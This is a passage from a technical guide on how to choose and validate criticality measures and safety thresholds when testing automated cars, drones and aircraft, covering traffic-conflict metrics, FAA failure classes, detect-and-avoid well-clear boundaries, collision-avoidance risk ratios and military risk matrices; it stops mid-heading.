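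Results from real roads are less clear. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) predicted crashes at five junctions in Leeds from conflicts in simulated traffic, where a machine-learning model trained on human driving controlled the cars. At the junction with the most crashes, the study predicted 4.25 a year, while the police had recorded an average of 2.67. All five predictions fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded rates. However, the junctions had only one to eight crashes each in three years, so the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five.

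The Leeds predictions have other weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues pooled the conflicts from all their simulation runs, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. Their printed formula leaves out the number of conflicts and applies morning rush-hour traffic to all 8,760 hours of the year. Counting simulated crashes directly worked even worse, turning a single crash in five simulated hours at one junction into 1,752 crashes a year.

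*A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues that had a relatively high prediction error for motorway lane changes, the closest case to the cut-in. Extreme value theory therefore seems more useful for comparing two designs than for proving that a car meets an absolute crash rate.

### Calculate whether there was still a way out

Crash rates can validate a measure on average, but testers need labels for individual scenarios to check whether it was right about each one. *Criticality Metrics Study for Safety Evaluation of Merge Driving Scenarios* (Imaseki, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2024) used videos of human drivers' near misses to check a measure for merging. People who label scenarios can judge cues that no formula includes, but they may disagree or be swayed by how the event ended. They should work independently and without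 seeing the measure's result.

Labels based on a simple rule are more consistent but can be circular. One earlier study counted a moment as dangerous only if the driver was braking harder than 0.23 g (2.3 m/s²) while travelling more slowly than the car in front. A measure based on deceleration has an advantage on such labels because deceleration is part of their definition.

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, avoid both problems by using the recording of what happened next. They replay a trip and, every tenth of a second, have a computer search for any combination of braking, accelerating and steering that would avoid a collision over the next two seconds. The tyres' grip limits the search, and the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. If no combination works, the collision is unavoidable,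 and a good measure should have indicated danger by then.

The researchers tested time to collision (TTC) and two more elaborate measures. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM), from a German research project, calculates how hard the car must brake or swerve if other vehicles keep their speed and direction. MPrISM, which NHTSA developed, assumes that one other vehicle makes the most dangerous move possible and that the car responds as well as it can.

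The test data consisted of 5,050 simulated drives of 400 m each on a straight three-lane highway, 50 of which ended in a crash. MPrISM reached the highest sensitivity but usually had lower precision (the share of alarms that are right) than PCM and TTC. PCM detected more of the dangerous moments than TTC at similar precision. The results are curves covering many thresholds, so no measure has a single score.

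Yan, Feng and colleagues' *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, which has a co-author from NHTSA, explains individual failures of three measures, TTC, PCM and MPrISM. In a crash caused by a cut-in, TTC did not flag the danger because the merging car was not yet in the same lane. PCM did not flag it because the merging car moved across more aggressively than PCM assumes. MPrISM did flag it, but in an ordinary overtaking case it falsely predicted a collision within 0.6 seconds. None of the three flagged a crash in which two cars moved into the same lane.

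Yan and colleagues also replayed a real crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. MPrISM detected the danger 0.7 seconds before the collision became unavoidable and PCM 0.5 seconds before, while TTC again failed to detect it.

The label is objective but narrow, because every alarm in a drive without a crash counts as false. If a car merges 20 m ahead and the automated car avoids it by braking hard, a measure that flags the merge loses precision, even though most testers would want to keep that scenario. The basic calculation also allows the car to swerve off the road. At a gap of 12 m, braking alone cannot prevent the collision under the EU's assumptions, but moving 1.8 m sideways in time takes only 3.1 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The calculation would therefore probably class the collision as avoidable, even with no free lane to swerve into.

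### Comparisons that leave out half the evidence

Wang and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt compared TTC with a new measure, the smallest acceleration needed to avoid a collision by braking, swerving left, swerving right or steering back. They first used a TTC-based filter to narrow highD, the drone recordings of German motorways, to 111 scenarios. The new measure exceeded 3.4 m/s², a threshold from earlier research, in seven of these.

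The new measure's advantage shows well in one scenario, where TTC fell to 0.09 seconds but the driver was already moving into a free lane and the manoeuvre never required more than 0.82 m/s². In another scenario, the measure reached 3.71 m/s² while the lowest TTC was 0.98 seconds. Wang and colleagues count this as a danger that TTC missed, but a tester using a TTC threshold of 1 second would have flagged it.

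They conclude that their measure has higher precision and sensitivity than TTC. The comparison cannot establish this, because the 111 scenarios have no independent labels for whether they were truly critical. The filter also discarded any critical scenario that TTC had rated as harmless, so the comparison cannot show whether their measure catches critical scenarios that TTC misses.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, used crashes as labels. To study which objects an automated car must detect, they selected 159 crash scenarios with 4,995 frames from the DeepAccident dataset. For each measure, they counted the crashes in which it flagged the other vehicle at least once and calculated the share of frames in which it did so. They then applied each measure in both directions, flagging the other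 vehicle if the measure rated either car as critical to the other.

| Measure | Crashes flagged at least once | Frames flagged | Frames flagged, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC below 1 s | 97.7% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| TTC below 4 s | 97.7% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Modified TTC below 4 s (includes acceleration) | 97.7% | 21.9% | 43.8% |
| Time to accident below 1.5 s | 100% | 97.6% | 99.6% |

The paper's "up to 100%" improvement in classification accuracy is a relative increase in the share of frames flagged, such as the rise from 21.9% to 43.8% for modified TTC. It does not mean the method classifies every frame correctly, and the share of crashes that modified TTC flagged at least once did not change.

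More flags are not necessarily better, because every drive in the test included a crash. A measure that flagged every vehicle at all times would have scored 100%. Time to accident may come close to doing that, because the formula Gamerdinger and colleagues give for it contains speeds but no distance. At the same speeds, it gives the same value for a car 5 m away as for one 100 m away. The reported percentages may also come from fewer than the stated 159 crashes, since no whole number out of 159 gives 97.7%, whereas all the percentages fit a total of 86.

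### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

Specificity matters so much because nearly all scenarios are uncritical. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 recorded scenarios are truly critical, and a measure has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| | Truly critical | Uncritical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

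Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged scenarios are critical, so the precision is 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of scenarios that are critical,

precision = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Perfect sensitivity would add only five correct alarms. Raising the specificity to 99.99% would cut the false alarms to about 100, and nearly half of all alarms would then be correct.

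The problem is worse for a measure that classifies every time step. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at between one in a billion and one in a million per time step. Even at one in a million, only about one in 10,500 alarms would be correct for a measure with the same sensitivity and specificity.

Precision measured on a test set therefore doesn't carry over to the road if dangerous cases are more common in the test set. About 1% of the drives in the study by Yan and colleagues ended in a crash. If a measure with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity classified whole drives, its precision would be 49% at that crash rate, but 0.9% if one drive in 10,000 were critical. Yan and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 seconds worked best for MPrISM on their data, but the best threshold may well be lower where crashes are rarer.

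### Choose the threshold for the use

The measure in the example filters data quite well, reducing a million scenarios to about 10,000. An analyst who spends two minutes on each scenario would need 336 hours to check these, instead of 33,000 for the full set. A second measure could reduce the work further. If it also had a specificity of 99% and its errors were independent of the first measure's, only about 100 false alarms would remain. In practice the errors often overlap, for example because both measures rely on the same faulty speed estimate.

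If the same measure triggered the emergency brake directly, it would cause 9,999 needless emergency stops for 95 justified ones. Suppose that a collision is 20 times as harmful as a needless stop, which may itself cause a rear-end crash, and that each justified stop prevents one collision. The 95 justified stops would then prevent as much harm as 1,900 needless stops cause, but the measure would cause more than five times that many needless stops.

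This reasoning also gives a rule for setting the threshold. If a missed danger costs M and a false alarm costs F, the system should act when the probability of danger exceeds

F / (F + M)

When M is 20 times F, the car should brake if the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. In filtering, a false alarm wastes two minutes of work, while a missed scenario may leave a fault in the car, so a recording is worth keeping at a far lower probability.

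Yan and colleagues consider sensitivity more important for a measure that safeguards an automated car's decisions, and precision more important for judging a vehicle's safety in road tests. Favouring sensitivity makes sense if the car responds to a warning by slowing gently or planning a new path. Before braking fully, the car needs stronger evidence, such as a second sensor confirming the obstacle. A developer can therefore set several thresholds on one measure, so that the car responds mildly at first and brakes hard only when a collision has become likely.

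### Measures validated on human drivers

The Malmö crashes, the driving simulator and the Leeds police records all involve human drivers. The number of crashes depends on how many conflicts occur and how likely each is to become a crash, and an automated car may change both. Suppose a driver notices a merging car only when the TTC is 1.8 seconds and the speed difference is 40 km/h. The careful driver in UN Regulation No. 157 needs about 2.2 seconds and would hit it, whereas an automated car with the EU's assumed reaction and braking needs only 1.18 seconds. The conflict is therefore less dangerous for the automated car, as long as it detects the other vehicle.

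If the measure doesn't pick out real danger, there may be no near misses to warn the tester. A car that brakes early for every vehicle it detects may have almost no conflicts, then crash at full speed into one its cameras miss. Extreme value theory assumes that crashes are the far end of the same smooth distribution as the near misses, so estimates based on it would miss this danger.

When simulated drivers in the Leeds study followed fixed rules, their lowest TTCs formed separate clusters instead of a smooth curve, and the predictions were either zero or statistically invalid. Liu and colleagues point out that others have obtained usable results with the same kind of driver after calibrating it to local traffic. An automated car that always brakes at the same TTC may produce similar clusters, so a tester should plot the distribution before extrapolating from it.

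Salah and colleagues report that some researchers have already applied extreme value theory to paths that automated vehicles recorded. Testers who do this should separate the automated car's own conflicts from those between the human drivers around it. They should also check their thresholds. Wang and colleagues call for a new analysis of their 3.4 m/s² limit, which dates from 2004, because automated cars drive differently.

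A measure of whether a collision was avoidable should carry over better, because it depends on what the car can do rather than on a driver's habits. But Yan and colleagues assume that the car perceives everything correctly. A tester can relax this assumption by calculating the measure twice, once from the true positions and once from the positions the car perceived. If only the first result shows danger, the measure works but the car's perception has failed.

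Waymo's driverless cars have now been in enough injury crashes for a direct test. If the company counted conflicts the same way in every city, it could check whether areas with more conflicts per mile also have more injury crashes per mile.

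## Set the criteria in aviation

Regulators base their thresholds for cars mainly on what the brakes or a careful driver could still achieve, but in aviation they usually derive them from an acceptable level of risk. For faults inside an aircraft, they classify each failure by its consequences and limit how often it may happen. For conflicts between aircraft, they define how close two aircraft may come and measure how much a safety system reduces the risk of collision. These two methods developed separately and use different units.

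### Limit each failure by its consequences

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one way for manufacturers of large aeroplanes to comply with section 25.1309, the rule on aircraft systems. The document divides failure conditions into five classes. A failure condition is the effect of one or more failures on the aeroplane and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the weather.

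| Class | Typical effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, passengers in distress and possibly injured | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ |
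| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 10⁻⁹ |

The word "about" allows a factor of two for major failures and a factor of three for the two worst classes, because data on component failures are imprecise. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures.

The limits are averages over the life of all aeroplanes of a type, but long flights must not make a risk that exists only during one phase look smaller. Suppose a fault in automatic landing would be catastrophic and has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. Dividing by the length of a ten-hour flight would give 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the limit. The FAA has the manufacturer divide by one hour instead, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and exceeds the limit.

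No single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The designer has to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and make sure that the aeroplane survives.

Further limits apply to failures that nobody notices when they happen. In one FAA example, a hidden failure occurs four times per million hours and mechanics check for it every 1,000 hours, so the probability that it is present can reach 0.4%. A catastrophe also requires a second failure, which has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ on a 2.5-hour flight. The combined probability is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The design still breaks the rules, because they limit the probability that the hidden failure is present to 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would meet that limit. This is a reason for testers to include failure scenarios that begin with one fault already in the system.

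### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to aircraft systems. It later assumed that an aeroplane has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 10% / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

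The divisor of 100 was used for convenience, because adding up the probabilities of all catastrophic conditions was impractical. An aeroplane with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the total risk that the authority intended. The FAA defends the figure on the grounds that aeroplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It adds that the figures are not targets for accident rates, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

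No test programme could confirm the limit directly, because the 3/n rule for driving without a failure would require three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. Manufacturers therefore calculate the probability of a catastrophe from component failure rates, and use tests mostly to check what happens after a failure.

### Use the classes to choose test conditions

The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aeroplane and its systems do, ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, and classify the result. They also consider what would make it worse, such as bad weather or a distant airport. ARP4761, a guide from the engineering body SAE International, describes the methods for the next stage. A fault tree works backwards from a failure condition to the combinations of faults that could cause it, while a failure modes and effects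 analysis works forwards from the ways each part can fail to the effects on the system.

The class largely determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. A review of the design and installation is usually enough for minor failures. For major failures, the manufacturer can often cite a similar system with a good record. Hazardous and catastrophic failures normally require a detailed analysis with probabilities.

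Ground, flight or simulator tests supplement the analysis where it leaves the effects uncertain. Crew reactions are a typical case. If an analysis assumes that pilots will notice an alert and switch off a faulty system in time, the manufacturer must verify that the alert appears, that pilots recognise it and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate probabilities for crew errors, so specialists judge these points, using simulator or flight tests in complex cases.

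Equipment also has to work properly when nothing has failed. The manufacturer shows this for the full normal operating range given in the flight manual, including any changes to that range under abnormal or emergency procedures. An engine failure, for example, may restrict the aeroplane to lower altitudes, and its other systems have to work at those altitudes too. The manufacturer must also consider turbulence, lightning and rain, but only up to the severity given in the certification standards.

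To combine failures with outside conditions, the manufacturer needs the exposure to each condition. The FAA publishes values that manufacturers can use without further justification:

| Condition | Accepted probability |
|---|---|
| Ordinary icing | 1 (assume it always occurs) |
| Go-around, in which the pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away | 7 in 10,000 flights |
| Strongest gust or turbulence in the design rules | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
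| Fire in a cargo compartment | 4 in 100 million flights |

Only about one flight in 1,400 involves a go-around, but the FAA counts it as part of normal operation. It is a baseline scenario because crews train for it and the aeroplane should handle it without difficulty. This criterion is clearer than the one in EU vehicle law, which mixes rarity with the need for an emergency response.

The frequency of the strongest gust, about 10⁻⁵ per hour, affects how reliable an aeroplane's gust protection must be. Suppose the aeroplane would break up if it met that gust with the protection out of order. To keep the combined probability at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the protection may be out of order for at most 1 hour in 10,000. It must also take more than one failure to disable the protection, because the FAA generally accepts a single failure combined with bad weather only if the weather is itself extremely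 remote (around 10⁻⁷ per hour or less), and this gust is about 100 times as frequent.

Exposure values can be very uncertain. The FAA lists two values for the proportion of flights on which the aeroplane gets slow enough to need a stall warning: 1 in 100, from in-service observation, and 4 in a million, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They differ by a factor of 2,500, so a manufacturer who uses the lower value could justify a much less reliable warning system. A careful tester would check whether the design still passes with the higher value.

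The FAA gave up on this approach for evacuation slides and emergency lighting because evacuations vary so much that it could not define suitable scenarios or calculate their probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### Define a near miss between aircraft

Failure classes don't cover a drone that flies towards another aircraft when nothing on the drone has failed. Testers assess that case by measuring the distance between the two aircraft.

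Collisions are too rare to count reliably, even in large simulations, so testers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are less than 500 ft (152 m) apart horizontally and less than 100 ft (30 m) apart vertically at the same moment. *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2* (Serres, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a simulation study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, used this measure to avoid modeling the shape of each aircraft. Because 500 ft is many times the width of a small drone, *A quantitatively derived NMAC analog for smaller unmanned aircraft systems* (2020) bases a separate measure for small drones on their risk of collision.

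A near mid-air collision means avoidance has failed, so testers need a wider boundary to mark where an encounter becomes critical. American rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other traffic but specify no distance. Pilots can judge the separation by eye, but a drone's detect-and-avoid system needs a quantitative definition, as Johnson, Mueller and Santiago explain in *Characteristics of a Well Clear Definition and Alerting Criteria* (2015).

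DO-365, a standard from the American aviation standards body RTCA, supplies one. Away from airports, a drone is no longer well clear of an aircraft with a working transponder, the radio device that reports its position or altitude, when all of these are true:

- The modified tau, a variant of time to collision, is 35 seconds or less.
- The two aircraft are on course to pass within 4,000 ft (1.2 km) of each other horizontally.
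- They are currently within 450 ft (137 m) of each other vertically.

Serres and colleagues took these values from edition B of the standard. Edition C followed in September 2022, according to RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022). In February 2026, the FAA adopted edition C, with an amendment called Change 1, as its minimum standard for new equipment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*. RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) describe the changes to edition B as minor and schedule edition D for December 2026. Testers should check the values against the edition that applies to their equipment.

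### Work through a head-on encounter

Suppose a drone and a light aircraft are flying straight at each other at the same altitude, 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) apart and closing at 300 knots. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives 36 seconds, which is above the limit of 35 seconds, so the drone would still be well clear.

The standard uses modified tau instead:

τ_mod = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

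Here r is the horizontal distance, c the closing speed and D a fixed distance of 4,000 ft, or 0.658 nautical miles. If r is no greater than D, modified tau is zero. For the head-on encounter, the result is

τ_mod = (3² − 0.658²) / (3 × 300) hours = 34.3 seconds

The drone has therefore already lost well clear, although neither aircraft has moved. Modified tau puts the boundary at 3.06 nautical miles instead of the plain formula's 2.92, so the aircraft reach it 1.7 seconds earlier. A tester who uses the wrong formula will misclassify encounters that fall between the two boundaries.

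The difference is much larger when aircraft converge slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, modified tau sets the boundary at 0.76 nautical miles, whereas the plain formula sets it at 0.19 nautical miles (360 m), where a slight turn by either aircraft could cause a collision. Modified tau also covers two aircraft flying side by side, 3,000 ft apart at the same speed. Their plain time to collision is infinite, as it is for a car tailgating another at the same speed, but their modified tau is zero.

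The vertical limit does not account for closing speed in this way. If the other aircraft is 1,000 ft above the drone and descending at 2,000 ft per minute, it will reach the drone's altitude in 30 seconds. By definition, the drone remains well clear for the first 16.5 of those seconds. Testers should therefore include steep climbs and descents, in which less than 35 seconds remain when the aircraft cross the boundary.

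The boundary is also smaller for other kinds of traffic. Against aircraft without a working transponder, the horizontal limit is 2,200 ft and the limit on modified tau is zero. Near an airport, the horizontal limit is 1,500 ft. In the head-on encounter, the drone would lose well clear 36.7 seconds before the collision if the other aircraft has a working transponder, but only 4.3 seconds before the collision if it doesn't.

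Four seconds would be too late to start reacting, because in the simulations by Serres and colleagues the equipment and radio link typically take 5 seconds to pass on information and commands. The remote pilot takes another 8 seconds on average to respond to an urgent warning. The software therefore predicts the loss of well clear and alerts the pilot in advance, with early alerts up to 50 seconds ahead in encounters away from airports.

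### Derive the boundary from a target probability

Engineers derive the well-clear boundary by simulating many encounters in which neither aircraft tries to avoid the other. For each candidate boundary, they calculate the share of encounters crossing it that become near mid-air collisions. They then adjust the boundary until this share meets a target. The panel that proposed the definition for large drones set the target at less than 5%, and the share for its boundary was 2.2%.

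A rough calculation shows where such figures come from. If the distances at which aircraft pass each other are spread evenly over the permitted range, the chance of a near mid-air collision is

500/4,000 × 100/450 = 2.8%

NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019) compares four candidates for traffic without transponders. The same calculation comes close to NASA's figure for each:

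| Horizontal limit | Limit on modified tau | Chance of a near mid-air collision | Rough estimate | Distance at which the drone must start to manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 ft | 15 s | 6.9% | 7.4% | 1.6 nautical miles |
| 2,000 ft | 15 s | 5% | 5.6% | 1.8 nautical miles |
| 2,200 ft | 0 s | 5% | 5.1% | 1.9 nautical miles |
| 2,500 ft | 25 s | 3.7% | 4.4% | 2.3 nautical miles |

The standard uses the 2,200 ft limit. The 2,500 ft limit would be safer, but the drone would have to detect other aircraft from farther away. Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, starting the manoeuvre at 2.3 instead of 1.9 nautical miles would take about twice the radar power, other things being equal. That matters for a drone with little room for heavy equipment.

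The larger boundary for aircraft with transponders also reflects more than safety. Many airliners carry TCAS II, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and issues instructions to climb or descend to avoid a collision. A major reason for the boundary's size was that the panel wanted drones to stay far enough away that they would rarely trigger these instructions. This reason doesn't apply to traffic without TCAS.

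As with the EU's braking formula for cut-ins, anyone can recalculate the boundary, but the 5% is still a judgement about acceptable risk. The result also depends on how realistic the simulated encounters are.

### Build realistic encounters from radar data

Lincoln Laboratory generates these encounters with statistical models of air traffic. An encounter model describes how often aircraft fly at particular speeds and altitudes, how they turn and climb, and how they approach each other. A computer can then draw millions of new encounters that resemble the recorded ones. Serres and colleagues used three models:

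- The correlated model covers encounters in which air traffic control is involved. The laboratory built it from radar recordings.
- The uncorrelated model covers encounters without air traffic control, such as those with aircraft that have no transponder.
- The terminal model covers take-offs and landings within 8 nautical miles of an airport. It combines airport radar data with position reports that volunteers collect for the OpenSky Network.

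Near mid-air collisions are so rare in recorded traffic that analysts oversample them from the correlated and uncorrelated models. They then reweight the results to match how often they expect each miss distance in real airspace.

Recorded traffic also has to be adapted to drones, which may fly more slowly than the aircraft in the data. The team generated ten million correlated encounters and tried to select one million with suitable speeds, altitudes and climb rates. Some combinations were too scarce, so the team filled about 40% of the set with random picks from the remainder. The resulting mix differs somewhat from the intended one, although the research organisation MITRE reviewed and accepted it. Testers whose drone mostly flies in one of the scarce combinations should not rely on an average over the whole set.

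The correlated model also draws on recorded traffic in which controllers had already kept most aircraft apart. An avoidance system therefore has few near mid-air collisions left to prevent, but there are many harmless encounters that a badly chosen turn could make worse.

### Measure the benefit with a risk ratio

The risk ratio compares the same encounters with and without the safety system:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

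A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it makes flying more dangerous. Serres and colleagues calculate a similar ratio for the loss of well clear.

Preliminary runs covered a medium-sized class of drone that received position broadcasts from the other aircraft. Its risk ratios in correlated encounters were comparable to the value of about 0.10 in an earlier study, and those in uncorrelated encounters were lower. Most of the remaining risk in the correlated encounters was induced, meaning it came from near mid-air collisions that would not have happened without the system. A better sensor might not prevent these if the system chooses the wrong manoeuvre or the drone is too slow to complete it. Testers should therefore report induced and unresolved cases separately.

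The preliminary results for airports probably make the system look somewhat better than it is. The team removed encounters that began with the aircraft already too close, which is fair because the system had no time to act. But they also removed encounters in which the software found no safe altitude to recommend, about 4% of the encounters with alerts. The team did not expect this to happen in real operation. However, these may be the corner cases a tester most needs to examine, so it would be better to report the results with and without them.

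The same method can set limits for equipment faults. Serres and colleagues interrupted the simulated radio link between pilot and drone for up to 60 seconds and measured how the risk ratio changed. They concluded that the 3-second interruption allowed by the relevant standard is acceptable.

A system with a low risk ratio can still produce constant alarms, so the team also divides the number of alerts by the number of near mid-air collisions that would have happened without the system. If two systems have the same risk ratio, the one with fewer alerts is preferable.

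The severity scale for encounters uses names similar to those of the failure classes. It runs from "minimum" for a loss of well clear to "hazardous" for a near mid-air collision and "catastrophic" for an actual collision. The head-on encounter at 300 knots is at least "minor" as soon as the drone loses well clear, because the relative speed exceeds 205 knots. It becomes "major" under the standard's formula when the aircraft have penetrated halfway into the protected volume.

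To compare a risk ratio with the limit of 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the tester also needs the exposure, which here means how often near mid-air collisions would occur without the system. Suppose that a drone without the system would have one near mid-air collision per 100,000 flight hours. A system with a risk ratio of 0.1 would reduce this to one per million hours. In airspace with ten times as many such conflicts, the same system with the same risk ratio would leave one per 100,000 hours.

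### Evaluate ACAS X

ACAS X is a newer family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu for large drones and ACAS sXu for smaller ones. Edition D of DO-365 is to add ACAS Xr, which RTCA is considering for air taxis. In Europe, a consultation on a standard to succeed TCAS II ran until 4 May 2026. According to Unmanned Airspace, the draft standard also covers unmanned aircraft and piloted helicopters.

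Testers can also use encounter models and risk ratios for ACAS X, but they need to state what they are comparing it with. Suppose that, compared with no system, TCAS II has a risk ratio of 0.2 and a new system has a risk ratio of 0.1 (both numbers are invented). The new system would remove 90% of the risk compared with no system, but its risk ratio compared with TCAS II would be 0.5, a 50% reduction.

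The figures of about 0.10 from the drone studies do not measure how well ACAS X performs. Serres and colleagues had the simulated pilot follow guidance from DAIDALUS, a NASA program, and left to future work both simulations of ACAS Xu and encounters in which the other aircraft follows instructions from TCAS. Those encounters matter because both aircraft may manoeuvre at once, and two sensible manoeuvres can cancel each other out if both aircraft climb. An average over a million encounters may also hide a few in which the system consistently fails, so researchers have used adaptive stress testing to search for such failures in ACAS X.

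The standard for smaller drones is changing too. ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* proposes to review the required risk ratios in light of new research and to explain how to comply with new probability-based definitions of loss of well clear and of the substitute for a collision.

### Europe's proposals for machine learning

Machine learning is hard to fit into the failure classes. If a camera system fails to detect a white glider against a cloud, no part has broken, so engineers have no component failure rate from which to calculate a probability. They also cannot fully describe a trained model's behaviour by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, as they do for conventional software.

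The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, for systems that assist people or work with them as a team. EASA intends to extend the specifications later to reinforcement learning and generative AI. It also plans a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

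How much of this a manufacturer can use depends on the system's level of automation. EASA (2026) distinguishes systems that assist people (Level 1), act under human oversight (Level 2), and operate with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). The first proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2. It would therefore cover a detector that points out traffic to a remote pilot, but a drone that avoids traffic entirely on its own would probably be at Level 3.

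EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions" and how it relates to the safety assessment. These conditions resemble the division into baseline, failure and critical scenarios, but the questions include no threshold for telling them apart. EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how heavily people rely on the system. A manufacturer could use the failure classes to decide how much evidence to gather. A detector whose errors could be catastrophic would need far more evidence on edge cases than one whose errors would slightly increase the crew's workload.

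### Group critical flight-control tests by operating conditions

The operational design domain (ODD), familiar from automated driving, is another way to organise such evidence. Krause, Reglitz and colleagues, in *Identification of Critical Test Scenario Groups for Aircraft Functions*, apply it to prototype flight-control software for a drone. They arrange the ODD as a hierarchy, in which a general condition such as wind could branch into crosswinds and gusts. This lets them divide the tests into smaller groups and decide which to run first.

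A program then generates random scenarios and runs them in a virtual model of the aircraft. Automatic observers compare the results with the ODD, and the researchers sort the critical tests into groups. Some groups check that the drone behaves as the ODD describes, while others test what it does outside those limits. For instance, if the ODD allows crosswinds of up to 20 knots, a test at 18 knots checks that the drone performs as promised, and a test at 25 knots shows whether it fails gently or loses control.

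Krause and colleagues report that the method found critical test cases for their prototype, which they could share with suppliers. This should help developers find problems before they assemble the real aircraft. But the observers can flag only what their rules describe, and random scenarios do not show how often a condition occurs in service. A manufacturer would still need failure classes to judge consequences and traffic or weather data to estimate exposure.

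## Set the criteria in military testing

Military testers ask whether a system could hurt people it should not, and whether it could fail its mission. Safety and mission success can conflict. A reconnaissance drone that turns back at the first sign of jamming seldom crashes, but it usually returns without images. To assess safety, American testers rate each possible accident by severity and probability. To assess mission success, they start from the missions that troops expect to carry out.

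The examples below use a hypothetical drone that flies ten-hour missions, with two hours flying out, six over the target area and two flying back.

### Rate the risk of an accident

The rating method is in the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), and the tables here follow that text. The standards catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (GlobalSpec, 2023) lists an amendment of 27 September 2023 as the current version. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026) still refers to edition E.

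The standard covers mishaps, which are events that unintentionally cause death, injury or damage. An enemy soldier whom a weapon kills as intended is therefore not a mishap, but a friendly soldier whom it mistakes for an enemy is. One of the listed effects is enough to put a mishap in a category:

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
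| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury that costs at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury without a lost working day | Less than $100,000 |

Environmental damage has its own grades. Because lives and money share a scale, losing an empty $30 million drone over a desert is graded "catastrophic", the same as killing someone. "Critical" here is a grade of harm, so it doesn't correspond to a critical scenario. Refuelling is routine, but it would be safety-critical under the standard because a fire could kill someone.

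The tester then combines severity with probability. The values in brackets are the standard's examples, which a programme may replace:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
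| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

No cell in this matrix is forbidden, but the risk level determines who must accept the risk. Under long-standing Pentagon policy, the programme manager accepts low and medium risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes accepts serious ones, and the service's top acquisition official accepts high ones. A representative of the troops must also formally agree to serious and high risks. The same procedure applies before a test that exposes people to a known hazard.

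Civil aviation, by contrast, limits the worst class of failure to about one in a billion flight hours. The argument for the military approach is that a commander may reasonably accept a danger in wartime that no airline could, and that a named person then has to answer for it. One objection is that the officials who accept the risk often also want the equipment delivered on time. The troops' representative provides some protection against this, but only for the two highest levels of risk.

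### What the probabilities are per

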